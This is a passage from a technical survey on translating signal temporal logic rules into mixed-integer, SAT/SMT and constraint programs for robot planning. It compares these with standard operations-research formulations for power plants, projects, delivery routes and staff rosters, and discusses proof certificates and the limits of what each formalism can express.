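From five robots on, each extra robot multiplied the time for the simpler task by between 4.5 and 8.6. The solver avoids the relaxation, but the number of choices still grows. The 2017 paper includes no mixed-integer comparison, on the grounds that its authors' earlier tests on similar problems had settled the question. The plans are also not optimal, because the optimiser minimises effort only for the sequence of regions that the SAT solver proposes.

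### Constraint programming

No published study seems to test CP-SAT on planning from temporal logic, so the evidence comes from scheduling. *RunSoC 2.0* (2026) assigns a car's software tasks to parts of a computer chip and compares CP-SAT with CBC, a free integer programming solver, and a genetic algorithm. CP-SAT found schedules for most problems with 500 tasks and several thousand jobs, while the other two found them only for smaller problems. CBC is much weaker than Gurobi, so the result does not show that CP-SAT would beat a commercial solver.

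Some temporal-logic tasks closely resemble scheduling problems. If travel times are whole numbers, as in Smith and Leahy's tests, a rule such as "spend 3 steps at the charger within the next 20, one robot at a time" is a task with a duration, a deadline and a shared resource. *LASER* (2026), a study of timber-building robots, describes constraint programming as a compact way to express task order, shared resources and safe distances. Smith and Leahy's problems would therefore be a good first test for CP-SAT. Nested rules are less promising because they unroll into "ands" and "ors", where CP-SAT's special constraints offer no advantage.

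### What the engineer can check afterwards

A returned plan is easy to check, whichever solver produced it. But "no plan exists" and "this plan is optimal" are claims about all the plans the solver did not return. Checking them requires a certificate, which is evidence an engineer can verify without trusting the solver.

For linear arithmetic, the basic certificate is a sum. To show that the tank cannot reach 2 metres at step 1, one adds the inequalities x(1) ≥ 2 and 1 ≥ x(1) to get 1 ≥ 2, which is false. Every contradictory set of linear inequalities has such a proof, sometimes after multiplying the inequalities by suitable positive numbers. A certificate for a whole search needs one of these sums for every case, plus a check that the cases cover everything. The tank's branch-and-bound proof has three cases:

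- a₃ = 1, where the final level is at least 2
- a₃ = 0 and a₂ = 1, where the level is at least 2 at step 2 and cannot fall
- a₃ = a₂ = 0, where the sum above gives a contradiction

For years, SAT solvers have produced proofs that a problem has no solution, which independent programs check. SMT proofs also include arithmetic steps. The SMT solver cvc5 can write proofs in the Alethe format, which separate checkers can read, and Z3 has its own proof format. To certify that a plan is optimal, the engineer can ask the solver whether one with a lower objective value exists and keep the proof that none does.

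Mixed-integer solvers are less able to produce proofs. The VIPR format records the branches and sums of constraints in a mixed-integer search, and SCIP can write such a record in its exact mode, which is slower than its ordinary mode. These records are hard to produce because presolve and cutting planes, which make modern solvers fast, change the constraints, and the record must justify every change. Gurobi and CPLEX do not write complete proofs. Constraint programming has the same problem with its special constraints, since each type of propagation needs its own justification. Research solvers can write proofs for some of these constraints.

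Rounding matters more for answers that no plan exists than for plans. Z3 uses exact fractions for linear arithmetic, whereas commercial mixed-integer solvers work with about 16 significant digits. If a doorway is exactly as wide as the robot, a rounding error can change the answer from "a plan exists" to "no plan exists". This is harmless in practice, because no real robot could follow such a plan. Badly scaled constraints, such as those with a very large M, cause more serious mistakes. Hoen and Gleixner's exact recheck of SCIP found few wrong decisions, but a single one can invalidate a claim that no plan exists if it discards a branch that contains a plan. Combining a SAT solver with an optimiser does not avoid the issue, since the optimiser also rounds. Shoukry and colleagues guarantee their answers only up to a user-set tolerance.

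Inexact solvers can still produce exact proofs. Suppose a solver should multiply x(3) ≥ 2 by 1 but returns the multiplier 0.999999. A checker that reads this multiplier as an exact fraction gets 0.999999 × x(3) ≥ 1.999998. Since the level is never negative, x(3) ≥ 1.999998, which is slightly weaker than the original bound but certainly true. A fast solver can therefore do the search while a small exact program confirms the result.

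A proof of this kind applies only to the constraints the solver received. If M is too small or the program encodes "until" incorrectly, the proof can be correct for those constraints but not for the intended problem.

### Choosing a solver

A mixed-integer solver such as Gurobi is the best first choice when the motion is continuous and there is an objective to minimize, because even an unfinished run can give a bound on how far its plan is from optimal. If Gurobi can't find a first plan, the SMT solver Z3 may find one within seconds, as it did in tests by Paul and colleagues, and the engineer can give that plan to Gurobi as a starting point.

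Z3 is a good first choice when any valid plan will do, when the task is mostly logic, or when the robots must replan often. It also suits an engineer without a commercial solver licence, because it was far ahead of SCIP. For large teams of identical robots, using an encoding that counts robots instead of naming them is likely to matter more than the choice of solver. A SAT solver paired with a convex optimiser is worth the extra programming when a problem combines many continuous variables with complicated logic.

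CP-SAT is free and worth trying whenever times, places and resources are whole numbers, even though nobody has yet published the comparison. If the answer "no plan exists" will support a safety claim, the engineer should confirm it with a solver that writes a checkable proof, though this may only be possible on a smaller version of the problem.

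## Which rules about time do operations research models already contain?

Operations researchers were writing rules about time as integer constraints before Pnueli's 1977 paper brought temporal logic to computer science. According to Elgersma, Aardal and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Formulations for Unit Commitment with Different Levels of Details*, Garver first modelled the scheduling of power stations in 1962. Tesch (2017), in *A Polyhedral Study of Event-Based Models for the Resource-Constrained Project Scheduling Problem*, traces the usual model for project scheduling to Pritsker and colleagues in 1969. Models of power stations, projects, delivery routes and staff rosters all have standard constraints for rules such as "once started, keep running for three hours". Most of these rules can also be written as short temporal-logic formulas, so one can compare the standard constraints with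 those an automatic translation would produce.

In the formulas below, G ("always") and F ("eventually") have their time bounds in square brackets, and G without bounds covers the whole horizon. "Starts" is true only at the step when something starts, while "has started" stays true from then on.

### Power plants

The unit commitment problem is to decide which generators to run over the next day or two, and at what output, so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost. Thermal generators cannot switch on and off freely. A coal unit, for example, needs time to cool after a shutdown. The usual model has four variables for each unit and time step. Three are binary: u(t) is 1 if the unit is on, v(t) is 1 if it starts, and w(t) is 1 if it stops. The fourth, p(t), is the unit's output. The constraint u(t) − u(t−1) = v(t) − w(t) links the binary variables.

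The table gives the rules for a unit that produces between 40 and 100 megawatts when it is on. "Rise" is the change in output since the previous step.

| Rule | Standard constraint | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| once started, stay on for at least 3 steps | v(t−2) + v(t−1) + v(t) ≤ u(t) | G (starts implies G[0,2] on) |
| once stopped, stay off for at least 2 steps | w(t−1) + w(t) ≤ 1 − u(t) | G (stops implies G[0,1] off) |
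| raise output by at most 20 per step | p(t) − p(t−1) ≤ 60u(t) − 40u(t−1) | G (on and not starting implies rise ≤ 20) |
| produce at most 50 in the first step | p(t) ≤ 100u(t) − 50v(t) | G (starts implies p ≤ 50) |

Even a simple rule such as the ramp limit in the third row needs a special case for startup. In the standard version, p(t) − p(t−1) is at most 20 if the unit was already on and at most 60 if it has just started. A limit of 20 in every period would stop the unit from ever starting, because its output has to jump from 0 to at least 40.

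The minimum up-time in the first row is the best-known case. Rajan and Takriti (2005), in *Minimum Up/Down Polytopes of the Unit Commitment Problem with Start-Up Costs*, derive the constraint for a minimum of U steps:

v(t−U+1) + … + v(t) ≤ u(t).

If the unit is off at step t, the left side is 0, because a unit that started in the last U steps would still be running. If the unit is on, the left side is at most 1, because a second start in those U steps would need a shutdown in between, which the minimum up-time rules out.

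A direct translation of the formula gives a separate constraint for each step in the window:

v(t) ≤ u(t), v(t) ≤ u(t+1), …, v(t) ≤ u(t+U−1).

Both versions allow the same schedules when the variables are 0 or 1, but their relaxations differ. Suppose U = 3 and a unit is off before step 1, with on-values 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, start-ups 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and shut-downs 0, 0.5, 0.5. No start-up value exceeds any on-value, so the direct constraints hold. The standard constraint for step 3 excludes these values because the start-ups add up to 1.5, which is more than u(3) = 0.5.

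If start-ups cost money, the solver would avoid this point anyway, since a single start-up of 0.5 gives the same on-values. But the direct version can also give a worse bound on the cost. Suppose one unit must meet demands of 50, 100 and 50 megawatts over three steps, each step with the unit on costs 1, and only the minimum up-time and maximum output limits apply.

| Encoding | On-values in the relaxation | Cost |
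|---|---|---|
| direct | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 2 |
| standard | 0.5, 1, 1 | 2.5 |
| true optimum | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

In the direct relaxation, half the unit starts at step 1 and the other half at step 2. Half of it then stops at step 3, when both halves should still be running. The standard constraint adds up the two half start-ups and forces u(3) to be 1. It works like the summed constraints for two-step stays.

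Rajan and Takriti prove that the minimum up-time and down-time constraints, together with a few simple inequalities, describe the convex hull of a single unit's on/off schedules. The remaining gap in the example comes from the demand constraint, which is not part of that description. Describing the same hull with on/off variables alone, and no start-up variables, requires exponentially many constraints.

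Rajan and Takriti also measured the difference on data from a real system with 32 generators and 72 time periods. With 26 of the generators, the solver CPLEX took 7,249 seconds with the direct constraints and 305 seconds with the standard ones. With all 32, it took 658 seconds with the standard constraints and had not finished after five hours with the direct ones. The power-market model in *Implementing a Unit Commitment Power Market Model in FICO Xpress-Mosel* (2014) also uses the direct constraints, with u(t) − u(t−1) in place of v(t), so they are not specific to temporal logic.

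Some tight constraints combine several rules. Suppose the unit may also produce at most 50 megawatts in its last step before a shutdown. The separate constraints are

p(t) ≤ 100u(t) − 50v(t) and p(t) ≤ 100u(t) − 50w(t+1).

Unit commitment specialists replace them with a single one:

p(t) ≤ 100u(t) − 50v(t) − 50w(t+1).

If u(t) = 1 and both v(t) and w(t+1) are one half, the separate constraints allow 75 megawatts and the combined one allows 50. The combined constraint is correct only if the minimum up-time is at least 2, because it would force a unit that ran for only one step to produce nothing in that step. The best constraint for two of the rules therefore depends on a third, so a program that translates one rule at a time would not find it.

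Researchers are still finding such constraints. In tests reported in *A Polyhedral Study on Unit Commitment* (2026), CPLEX solved 1 of 20 problems to optimality within an hour with an existing formulation, and 15 of 20 after the researchers tightened it. But there may be no single best formulation. Elgersma and colleagues cite a comparison in which the fastest formulation varied between problems, and even between runs of the same problem.

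### Projects and machines

Project scheduling assigns start times to activities that depend on each other and share workers or machines. *Fifty years of research on resource constrained project scheduling explored* (Artigues, Hartmann and Vanhoucke, 2025) dates the version with limited resources to the 1960s. The simplest models have one variable for each activity, its start time S. In the table, activity a lasts 4 steps and activity b lasts 3.

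| Rule | Standard constraint | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| b starts only after a has ended | S_b ≥ S_a + 4 | G (b has started implies a has ended) |
| b starts at least 2 steps after a starts | S_b ≥ S_a + 2 | G (a starts implies G[0,1] b has not started) |
| c starts at most 6 steps after a starts | S_c ≤ S_a + 6 | G (a starts implies F[0,6] c has started) |
| a and b never run at the same time | S_b ≥ S_a + 4 − M(1 − y) and S_a ≥ S_b + 3 − My | G not (a runs and b runs) |

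The second and third rules come from a small example in *Proactive and Reactive Constraint Programming for Stochastic Project Scheduling with Maximal Time-Lags* (2024). They need no binary variables. A step-by-step translation of the third formula would have an "or" with seven alternatives for every step at which *a* might start. The scheduling model avoids this because *a* starts exactly once, so one number gives its start time. This would not work for "answer every request within 6 steps" if the number of requests depends on the plan.

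*Solving the Resource Constrained Project Scheduling Problem with Generalized Precedences* (2010) explains that when activities have fixed durations, every minimum or maximum lag between two of them can take the form "S_j is at least S_i plus a number". The number is negative for a maximum lag, so the third rule becomes S_a ≥ S_c − 6. If c must also start at least 1 step after b, the rules together put c between 3 and 6 steps after a. If the maximum lag were 2 instead of 6, no schedule would exist. As long as no resources are involved, a path calculation on a graph of the activities detects such conflicts without branching.

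The fourth rule involves a choice of order, so it needs the binary variable y. With y = 1, a goes first, and with y = 0, b does. For resources that several activities can share, this approach becomes awkward, and modellers often switch to a time-indexed model. It has a binary variable x_j(t) for each activity j and step t, which is 1 if j starts at t. An activity is running at step t if it started within its last few steps. If a needs 3 workers, b needs 2 and only 4 are available, the constraint is

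3[x_a(t−3) + x_a(t−2) + x_a(t−1) + x_a(t)] + 2[x_b(t−2) + x_b(t−1) + x_b(t)] ≤ 4.

Both sums have the same form as the sum in the minimum up-time constraint. The corresponding formula is G (workers in use ≤ 4), where the number of workers in use is a signal that changes over time.

Time-indexed models can also express precedence in a weak or a strong form. The weak constraint compares average start times, while the strong one applies at every step. *Two Communities, One Problem* (2026) describes the strong form as letting an activity start only to the extent that the one before it is complete. Suppose a precedes b and lasts 2 steps, and the relaxation starts half of a at step 0, half of a at step 4, and all of b at step 4. The average start of a is 2, so the weak constraint allows b to start at 4. This schedule violates the strong constraint, because only half of a is complete when all of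 b starts.

Here a direct translation gives the strong form. The formula G (b has started implies a has ended) unrolls into one condition per step, and if the model has binary variables for "has started" and "has ended", each condition becomes "b has started" ≤ "a has ended". Other choices of variables can give a weaker form. According to *A note on time-indexed formulations for the resource-constrained project scheduling problem*, earlier models based on whether an activity is in progress had weaker relaxations than the classical ones, but a change of variables produced a stronger version. *Strong Bounds for Resource Constrained Project Scheduling* (2019) reports that the strong versions for all three kinds of variable (starts now, has started, in progress) are equally tight. A translator that starts from "in progress" statements, which are natural in STL, could easily produce the weak version.

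### Delivery routes

In vehicle routing, the planner decides which vehicle visits which customer and in what order. A binary variable x_ij is 1 if a vehicle drives straight from i to j, and T_i is the time of the visit to i. If the drive takes d_ij, the constraint

T_j ≥ T_i + d_ij − M(1 − x_ij)

makes the times consistent with the route. With these variables, rules about time become short. A customer who accepts deliveries from 9 to 11 gets 9 ≤ T_i ≤ 11, which corresponds to F[9,11] (at i). A parcel needs its pick-up before its delivery, so T_delivery ≥ T_pickup, and both visits must belong to the same vehicle. In temporal logic, the order is "(not delivered) until picked up, and eventually delivered".

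Longer visits need a nested formula. *Time Window Temporal Logic* (2016) gives the example "stay at A for 4 time steps within the window [0, 10]". In STL, this is F[0,6] G[0,4] A, and the engineer has to shorten the outer window from 10 to 6 to leave room for the stay. A routing model needs only one variable, the start time of the visit, which must lie between 0 and 6.

In 2008, Karaman and Frazzoli combined the two traditions. Karaman and Frazzoli, in *Vehicle Routing Problem with Metric Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that standard routing models require a visit to every customer, while many missions involve alternatives, such as "visit either of these two suppliers". Their method starts from a routing model for drones and makes the visits optional. Each basic statement p, such as "target 4 has been serviced", gets a binary variable ξ for whether it ever becomes true and a continuous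 variable τ for when it first does. The translation then has two steps:

1. Replace each temporal operator by conditions on ξ and τ. "Eventually p, within 1.5 hours" becomes ξ = 1 and τ ≤ 1.5. "Never p in the first 0.4 hours" becomes τ ≥ 0.4.
2. Give each condition a truth variable with a two-sided big-M constraint, and join these with the usual constraints for "and" and "or".

The method has no time grid, so a longer deadline does not make the program any larger.

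In the paper's example, three drones must service either targets 1, 4 and 5 within 1.5 hours or targets 2 and 3 within 0.7 hours. Target 4 is off limits for the first 0.4 hours. Under the first option, drone 1 must land at a particular site after the visit to target 4, even if it services nothing itself. In the best plan, drone 2 services all three targets, and drone 1 waits about 3 minutes at the launch site so that it does not land too early. When Karaman and Frazzoli changed only the 0.4 hours in the formula to 0.5, the best plan switched to targets 2 and 3, using drones 2 and 3.

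The method covers only part of metric temporal logic, because temporal operators may apply only to basic statements and their negations. This excludes the nested formula for a four-step stay and rules such as "after each inspection, return to base within an hour". Karaman and Frazzoli make the same assumption in *Complex Mission Optimization for Multiple-UAVs using Linear Temporal Logic*, which handles ordering rules such as "not target 3 until target 2, and not target 2 until target 1", but no deadlines. They note that the assumption can be relaxed by allowing only one statement to change at a time, but that this makes the computation considerably longer. More recent work, such as *Optimal On the fly Route Planning with Rich Transportation Requests* (2025), uses temporal logic for passenger and freight requests more complex than a trip from A to B.

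### Staff rosters

A roster gives each employee a sequence of activities, and labour rules restrict which sequences are allowed. *A Regular Language Membership Constraint for Finite Sequences of Variables* (Pesant, 2004) introduced a constraint that allows exactly the sequences that a given finite automaton accepts. Constraint programmers call it the "regular" constraint, after the class of languages that finite automata recognise.

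Suppose nobody may work fewer than three periods in a row. The automaton has four states: "off", "first period", "second period" and "third period or later". From "off", the employee can stay off or move to "first period". The employee must then move to "second period" and on to "third period or later". From there, the employee can keep working or go off. The corresponding formula is G (starts work implies G[0,2] works), the same as for the generator.

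Côté, Gendron and colleagues (2009), in *Formal languages for integer programming modeling of shift scheduling problems*, turn the automaton into a network with one layer for each period, where each layer is a copy of the automaton's states. They send one unit of flow from the first layer to the last. Each path through the network is a valid sequence, so scheduling a single employee with no other constraints is a shortest-path problem, and its linear relaxation is exact.

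The network also reproduces the constraint of Rajan and Takriti. Let u(t) be the total flow in the three working states and v(t) the flow that enters "first period" at step t. One step later, all of that flow is in "second period", and two steps later it is in "third period or later". At step t, the three working states therefore contain at least v(t), v(t−1) and v(t−2), which gives

v(t−2) + v(t−1) + v(t) ≤ u(t).

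Power-system researchers found this constraint by studying one particular rule. The automaton gives it mechanically, at the price of some extra flow variables.

Côté and colleagues tested the method on one-day rosters for a shop, with 12 employees and 96 periods of 15 minutes. Each stretch of an activity had to last at least an hour, and employees needed a break or lunch between two different activities. They put these rules into the automaton and kept others, such as the limits on total hours, as ordinary linear constraints. For comparison, they wrote a conventional model by hand, which expresses the one-hour minimum in the direct form. They gave CPLEX an hour for each of ten problems with one work activity:

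| Model | Solved to within 1% | No schedule found | Times when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| written by hand | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 2,142 s |
| automaton | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 to 132 s |

With two work activities, the automaton model solved seven of ten problems, while the hand-written model never produced a schedule. The tightness of the relaxations explains only part of this difference, since both models gave the same bound on six of the ten one-activity problems. On the largest of those problems, the hand-written program also had about nine times as many variables and constraints combined, even after presolve. Putting more rules into the formal language did not always help. Côté and colleagues also built a version with all the work rules in a context-free grammar, which is more powerful than an automaton. Its programs were much larger, and it failed to produce a schedule for three of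 the ten problems.

Designing the automaton by hand takes skill. *On the Use of Regular Languages to Model Personnel Scheduling Problems* calls the lack of a general method for doing so a significant drawback of the approach, and addresses it with automata for four standard rules and four operations for combining them. Rostering researchers thus developed something similar to a temporal logic, with a small set of patterns and a program that builds the constraints.

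### Tight constraints and automatic translation

Operations researchers have constraints that closely fit particular combinations of rules, such as the combined limit on a generator's first and last steps. Some of these took years to develop. For ramp limits combined with start and stop limits, Elgersma and colleagues prove that their formulation gives the convex hull over two periods, and note that the known extensions to longer horizons can need exponentially many constraints. A translator that works through a formula one operator at a time does not use such results, so it would produce the direct version of the minimum up-time rule, which was more than 20 times slower in one of Rajan and Takriti's tests.

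On the other hand, a general translator accepts rules that have no standard constraint. For example, an operator might require that whenever a generator trips, it must within 6 hours either return to full power for 2 hours or begin an 8-hour shutdown:

G (trips implies F[0,6] (G[0,2] full power or G[0,8] off)).

A unit commitment modeller would have to choose new variables, derive the constraints and check that they are correct. Raman and colleagues' translation does this automatically, and changing 6 hours to 4 means changing one number. It also avoids some errors. Rajan and Takriti's paper describes the minimum up-time rule correctly in the text, but the printed range of the direct constraint is one step too long. A generator with a minimum up-time of 3 would therefore have to run for 4 steps. Someone who copied the formula into a program might not notice, because every schedule the program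 returned would still be valid.

A translator could combine the two approaches by recognising "whenever it starts, it stays on for U steps" in a formula, inserting the summed constraint for that part and translating the rest in the usual way. For rules about a single sequence of on/off choices, it could also build an automaton and use the network flow, as long as the automaton stays small.

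## Can temporal logic state anything that mixed-integer constraints cannot?

Over a limited number of steps, temporal logic can state essentially nothing that mixed-integer constraints cannot. It can state rules that linear constraints alone cannot, but mixed-integer programs also have binary variables. These let a program state every bounded STL rule with linear predicates, provided that the signals are bounded and the rule contains no strict inequalities. Mixed-integer programs can also state some rules that STL cannot, such as a daily energy budget. Temporal logic can state more when the horizon is infinite or the rules concern probabilities or several runs, though finite programs exist for many of these cases too.

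### Against linear constraints alone

If linear constraints allow two plans, they also allow the average of those plans, so they cannot express the tank's target rule. They also cannot express "at step 2, be at A or B" in the 5-metre corridor, where site A is x ≤ 1 and site B is x ≥ 3, because the average of 1 and 3 metres is 2 metres, which is at neither site.

Extra continuous variables do not let linear constraints describe a non-convex set of plans. If two plans each meet the constraints with some values of the extra variables, the average of the plans meets them with the average of those values. A single "or" can therefore take STL beyond linear constraints, though not every "or" does, since "x ≥ 2 or x ≥ 3" just means x ≥ 2.

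### Every bounded formula is a finite union of polyhedra

A program can list all the ways to satisfy a formula. It first unrolls the formula into "ands" and "ors" and pushes each "not" down to the predicates. It then works upwards from the predicates:

- A linear predicate at one step gives a list with one polyhedron, which contains all plans that meet the inequality.
- "Or" joins the lists of its parts.
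- "And" intersects every polyhedron in one list with every polyhedron in the other. The intersection of two polyhedra is again a polyhedron.

A bounded formula unrolls into finitely many predicates, so the list of polyhedra is always finite. A plan obeys the formula exactly when it lies in at least one of them. Linear dynamics and limits on the state only add linear constraints to each polyhedron, so the plans that are also physically possible still form a finite union of polyhedra.

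For the rule "at steps 0 and 1, eventually within two steps A", the list has one polyhedron for each of the nine selections from the ranked search, and three of them contain all the others. With A now the region x ≥ 3, the three are

- x(1) ≥ 3
- x(2) ≥ 3
- x(0) ≥ 3 and x(3) ≥ 3

Kordabad and colleagues prove the result for every bounded STL formula. Their ranked search tries the ways of satisfying a formula one at a time. They also prove that a plan's robustness is the largest margin of any way, where a way's margin is the smallest among its predicates. For the positions 3.5, 2.8, 2 and 3.3, the three ways have margins of −0.2, −1 and 0.3, so the robustness is 0.3. The definition of robustness gives the same number, because the largest margins in the two windows, steps 0 to 2 and steps 1 to 3, are 0.5 and 0.3, and "always" takes the smaller.

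Rules about what must not happen work the same way. Kordabad and colleagues list the four ways to break "A until B, between steps 1 and 2", under the definition in which A must still hold when B becomes true: A fails at step 0, A fails at step 1, B fails at both steps 1 and 2, or B fails at step 1 and A fails at step 2.

### Which unions binary variables can represent

In 1984, Robert Jeroslow and James Lowe determined which sets a mixed-integer program can describe. Their theorem uses the recession cone of a polyhedron, the set of directions in which one can move forever without leaving it. For a bounded polyhedron, this cone contains only the zero vector. In the version for binary variables given in Vielma's *Mixed Integer Linear Programming Formulation Techniques* (2012), linear constraints with binary variables can describe a set if and only if it is a finite union of polyhedra with the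 same recession cone.

For one half of the proof, fixing the n binary variables at any of their 2ⁿ settings leaves a set of linear constraints, whose solutions form a polyhedron or the empty set. The recession cone of a non-empty polyhedron is the set of directions in which one can move forever without leaving it. This cone depends only on the coefficients of the continuous variables, which are the same for every setting, so all the non-empty polyhedra share it. For the other half, the convex hull formulation provides the required mixed-integer program.

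If every signal has an upper and a lower limit, all the polyhedra are bounded and the condition holds automatically. Strict inequalities aside, every bounded STL rule with linear predicates then has an exact mixed-integer encoding.

If signals are unbounded, some rules cannot be encoded with linear constraints and binary variables. Suppose the corridor is infinite in both directions and the rule is "x ≤ 1 or x ≥ 3". The region x ≤ 1 allows endless travel to the left. By the theorem, any such encoding of the rule would also have to allow endless travel to the left from x = 3, which would take the robot through x = 2, where the rule is broken. The failure of big-M constraints on unbounded signals is therefore a limit of all linear models with binary variables.

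*A Principled Approach to MILP Modeling* (Hooker, 2008) gives a practical example in which a pump costs 5 to switch on and 2 for each unit of water. The convex hull formulation simplifies to cost ≥ 5y + 2x, where x is the amount of water and y is 1 if the pump is on. Nothing links y to x, so the solver sets y to 0 and can pump any amount of water without incurring the switch-on cost. Adding the limit x ≤ My solves the problem.

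Nonlinear convex constraints can replace the limit. *Regularity in mixed-integer convex representability* (Lubin, Zadik and Vielma, 2017) shows that such constraints remove the condition on recession cones. For the endless corridor, the program splits x into x₁ + x₂ with x₁ ≤ λ₁ and x₂ ≥ 3λ₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are binary and add up to 1. If λ₂ = 0, x₂ should be 0, but the constraints allow any non-negative value, so they wrongly allow x = 1 + 1 = 2. Adding x₂² ≤ t₂λ₂, where t₂ is a new variable, forces x₂ to be 0 when λ₂ = 0. When λ₂ = 1, t₂ can be as large as necessary, so the constraint has no effect. A matching constraint on x₁ completes the encoding.

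The theorem also covers robustness scores. Vielma proves that binary variables can describe the graph of a continuous function on a bounded region if and only if the function is piecewise linear, meaning that it follows one of finitely many linear formulas in each part of the region. Robustness with linear predicates is such a function, because it takes minimums and maximums of linear ones. For "eventually", Tumova and colleagues write the constraints as

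- ρ ≥ μ(x(t)) for every step t in the window
- ρ ≤ μ(x(t)) + M(1 − δ(t)) for every step t in the window
- the binary variables δ(t) add up to at least 1.

The first line keeps ρ from falling below the largest margin, and the other two keep ρ from rising above it. A program can therefore use the exact score in any linear constraint, for example to require that one rule's margin be twice another's.

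### Strict inequalities

The set that a mixed-integer program describes always includes its boundary, as Vielma notes, so no such program can exactly represent "not (x ≥ 2)", which means x < 2.

Positive normal form replaces x < 2 with x ≤ 2. This usually changes little, but it can make an impossible rule satisfiable. For example, "x ≥ 2 and not (x ≥ 2)" is a contradiction, but x = 2 satisfies it after the replacement. Kordabad and colleagues avoid this by requiring a margin δ in every predicate. The rule becomes x ≥ 2 + δ and x ≤ 2 − δ, which has no solution. The margin also excludes valid plans that pass within δ of a boundary.

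Bounded temporal-logic formulas and mixed-integer constraints differ only at the boundaries of the sets they describe. In *Mixed-integer bilevel representability*, Basu, Ryan and Sankaranarayanan (2018) consider finite unions of sets defined by a mix of strict and non-strict inequalities. They prove that combining these unions with "and", "or" and "not", the operations used to build a bounded formula, gives another such union.

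### The daily energy budget

Let p₁, p₂ ≥ 0 be a building's energy use in two time steps, with a budget of p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1. This budget is a single linear inequality, but no STL formula with predicates on p can express it.

Each STL predicate concerns one step, so each way to satisfy a formula combines a condition on p₁ with a separate condition on p₂. With linear predicates, these conditions define a rectangle. Finitely many rectangles cannot cover exactly the plans within the budget. Infinitely many plans use the whole budget, such as (0.3, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.4), so at least one rectangle would have to contain two of them. A rectangle containing these two also contains (0.6, 0.7), which uses 1.3 and exceeds the budget. The same happens with any other pair. Curved predicates do not help, because the argument relies only on the two conditions being separate.

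A staircase of rectangles can approximate the budget constraint p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1. Suppose a plan is allowed if it satisfies "p₁ ≤ k/10 and p₂ ≤ 1 − k/10" for at least one integer k from 0 to 10. These eleven cases allow every plan that uses at most 0.9 and none that exceeds the budget. For a day of 24 hours, a staircase with the same accuracy would have more than 10³² cases.

The usual solution is to add a running total to the state, with E(0) = 0 and E(t+1) = E(t) + p(t). The budget is then a predicate on one step, E(24) ≤ 1. A budget for every 24-hour window is more awkward because it limits the difference between two totals, E(t+24) − E(t), so the engineer also has to store the older total in the state.

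*Control Synthesis using Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Integral and Derivative Predicates* (Buyukkocak, Aksaray and Yazıcıoğlu, 2021) extends STL with predicates on the sum of a signal over a window and translates them into mixed-integer constraints. In one of its examples, a signal takes the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, and at some point two consecutive values must add up to at least 3. The last pair adds up to exactly 3, so the robustness is 0. A mixed-integer program can express this requirement without an extension, because a sum of variables is already a linear expression. One binary variable for each pair indicates which pair meets the requirement.

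If the state at the last step contains the whole plan, STL and linear constraints with binary variables can state exactly the same rules on bounded signals, apart from strict inequalities. Every linear inequality on the plan is then a predicate on that one step, and an "or" of "ands" of these predicates can state any finite union of polyhedra.

### Short formulas and many cases

A short formula can represent a huge number of polyhedra. If a robot must be at A or B at each of n steps, the valid plans form 2ⁿ separate polyhedra, or 1,024 for ten steps. The standard mixed-integer encoding also avoids listing them, since it needs one binary variable per step.

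Any mixed-integer encoding of this rule over n steps needs at least n integer variables. There are 2ⁿ plans in which the robot is at either 1 or 3 metres at every step, and the midpoint of any two of them breaks the rule because it puts the robot at 2 metres at some step. Lubin and colleagues prove that a set containing w points whose pairwise midpoints all lie outside the set requires at least log₂ w integer variables. This holds even if the program may use nonlinear convex constraints and integers larger than 1.

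The size of a translated program grows with the number of subformulas times the number of steps, regardless of how many cases the formula has. A formula can still be much shorter than its program. For example, "always, from 0 to 1,000,000" unrolls into a million constraints. Operations researchers also avoid writing these out by hand, because their modelling languages have had expressions such as "for every t from 0 to 1,000,000" for decades.

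When a rule counts time steps, a mixed-integer program can be far shorter than the STL formula. For example, a US standard for connecting equipment to the power grid allows the voltage to exceed 1.7 times its normal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in total in any minute. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a counting operator to STL for such rules, on the grounds that STL cannot express them. STL can express this rule on a finite time grid, because the rule only requires counting steps, not summing real values. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a minute has 600,000 steps, and at most 16 may exceed the limit. The formula can require that among any 17 steps, at least one stays within the limit. But there are about 5 × 10⁸³ ways to choose 17 steps, so nobody could write the formula out.

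Nesting temporal operators shortens some counting formulas. For example, "visit A at least twice" can be written as "eventually (A and, from the next step on, eventually A)". This does not directly work for a limit over a fixed window, such as a minute, because the inner window starts at the first visit and not at the start of the minute.

A mixed-integer program needs one binary variable z(t) for each step and the constraints

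v(t) ≤ 1.7 + 0.3z(t), and the z(t) in each minute add up to at most 16.

The M of 0.3 comes from the ban on values above 2. A program with 600,000 binary variables per minute is not difficult to write, but it could still be difficult to solve.

### Rules with no end

The union argument applies only to finite horizons. For infinite paths through a finite system, the lasso encodings are still finite programs, and they find a plan whenever one exists if the plan length is large enough. In a continuous system, even "always" with one linear predicate can describe a set that isn't a finite union of polyhedra. Suppose a planner steers a point for five steps, after which the point circles the origin forever at one radian per step, and its x-coordinate must never exceed 1 from then on. Because the point comes arbitrarily close to every angle, it meets this requirement if and only if its distance from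 the origin at step 5 is at most 1. The allowed positions form a disc, which is not a finite union of polyhedra. One convex quadratic constraint is enough here. But for systems that follow different linear models in different regions, even whether the state ever reaches a given region is undecidable, so no method can construct an exact finite program for every case.

*Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis* (Matheu, Baras and Belta, 2026) describes a way to plan when the rule extends past the end of the plan. Its truth variables take the values −1 for false, 0 for unknown and 1 for true. If a plan ends at step 6, "reach the charger between steps 0 and 10" is true if the robot has already reached it and unknown otherwise. "Stay off the road between steps 0 and 10" is false if the robot has already been on the road and unknown otherwise. The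 program is finite and distinguishes rules the plan has broken from rules whose truth is still unknown, but it cannot guarantee that the robot will satisfy the unknown ones later.

### Rules about probability

An STL formula applies to one signal at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues list other forms of safety specification for guaranteed-safe AI, including probabilistic temporal logic, rules that compare several runs, and counterfactual queries. They note that reward functions typically cannot express these.

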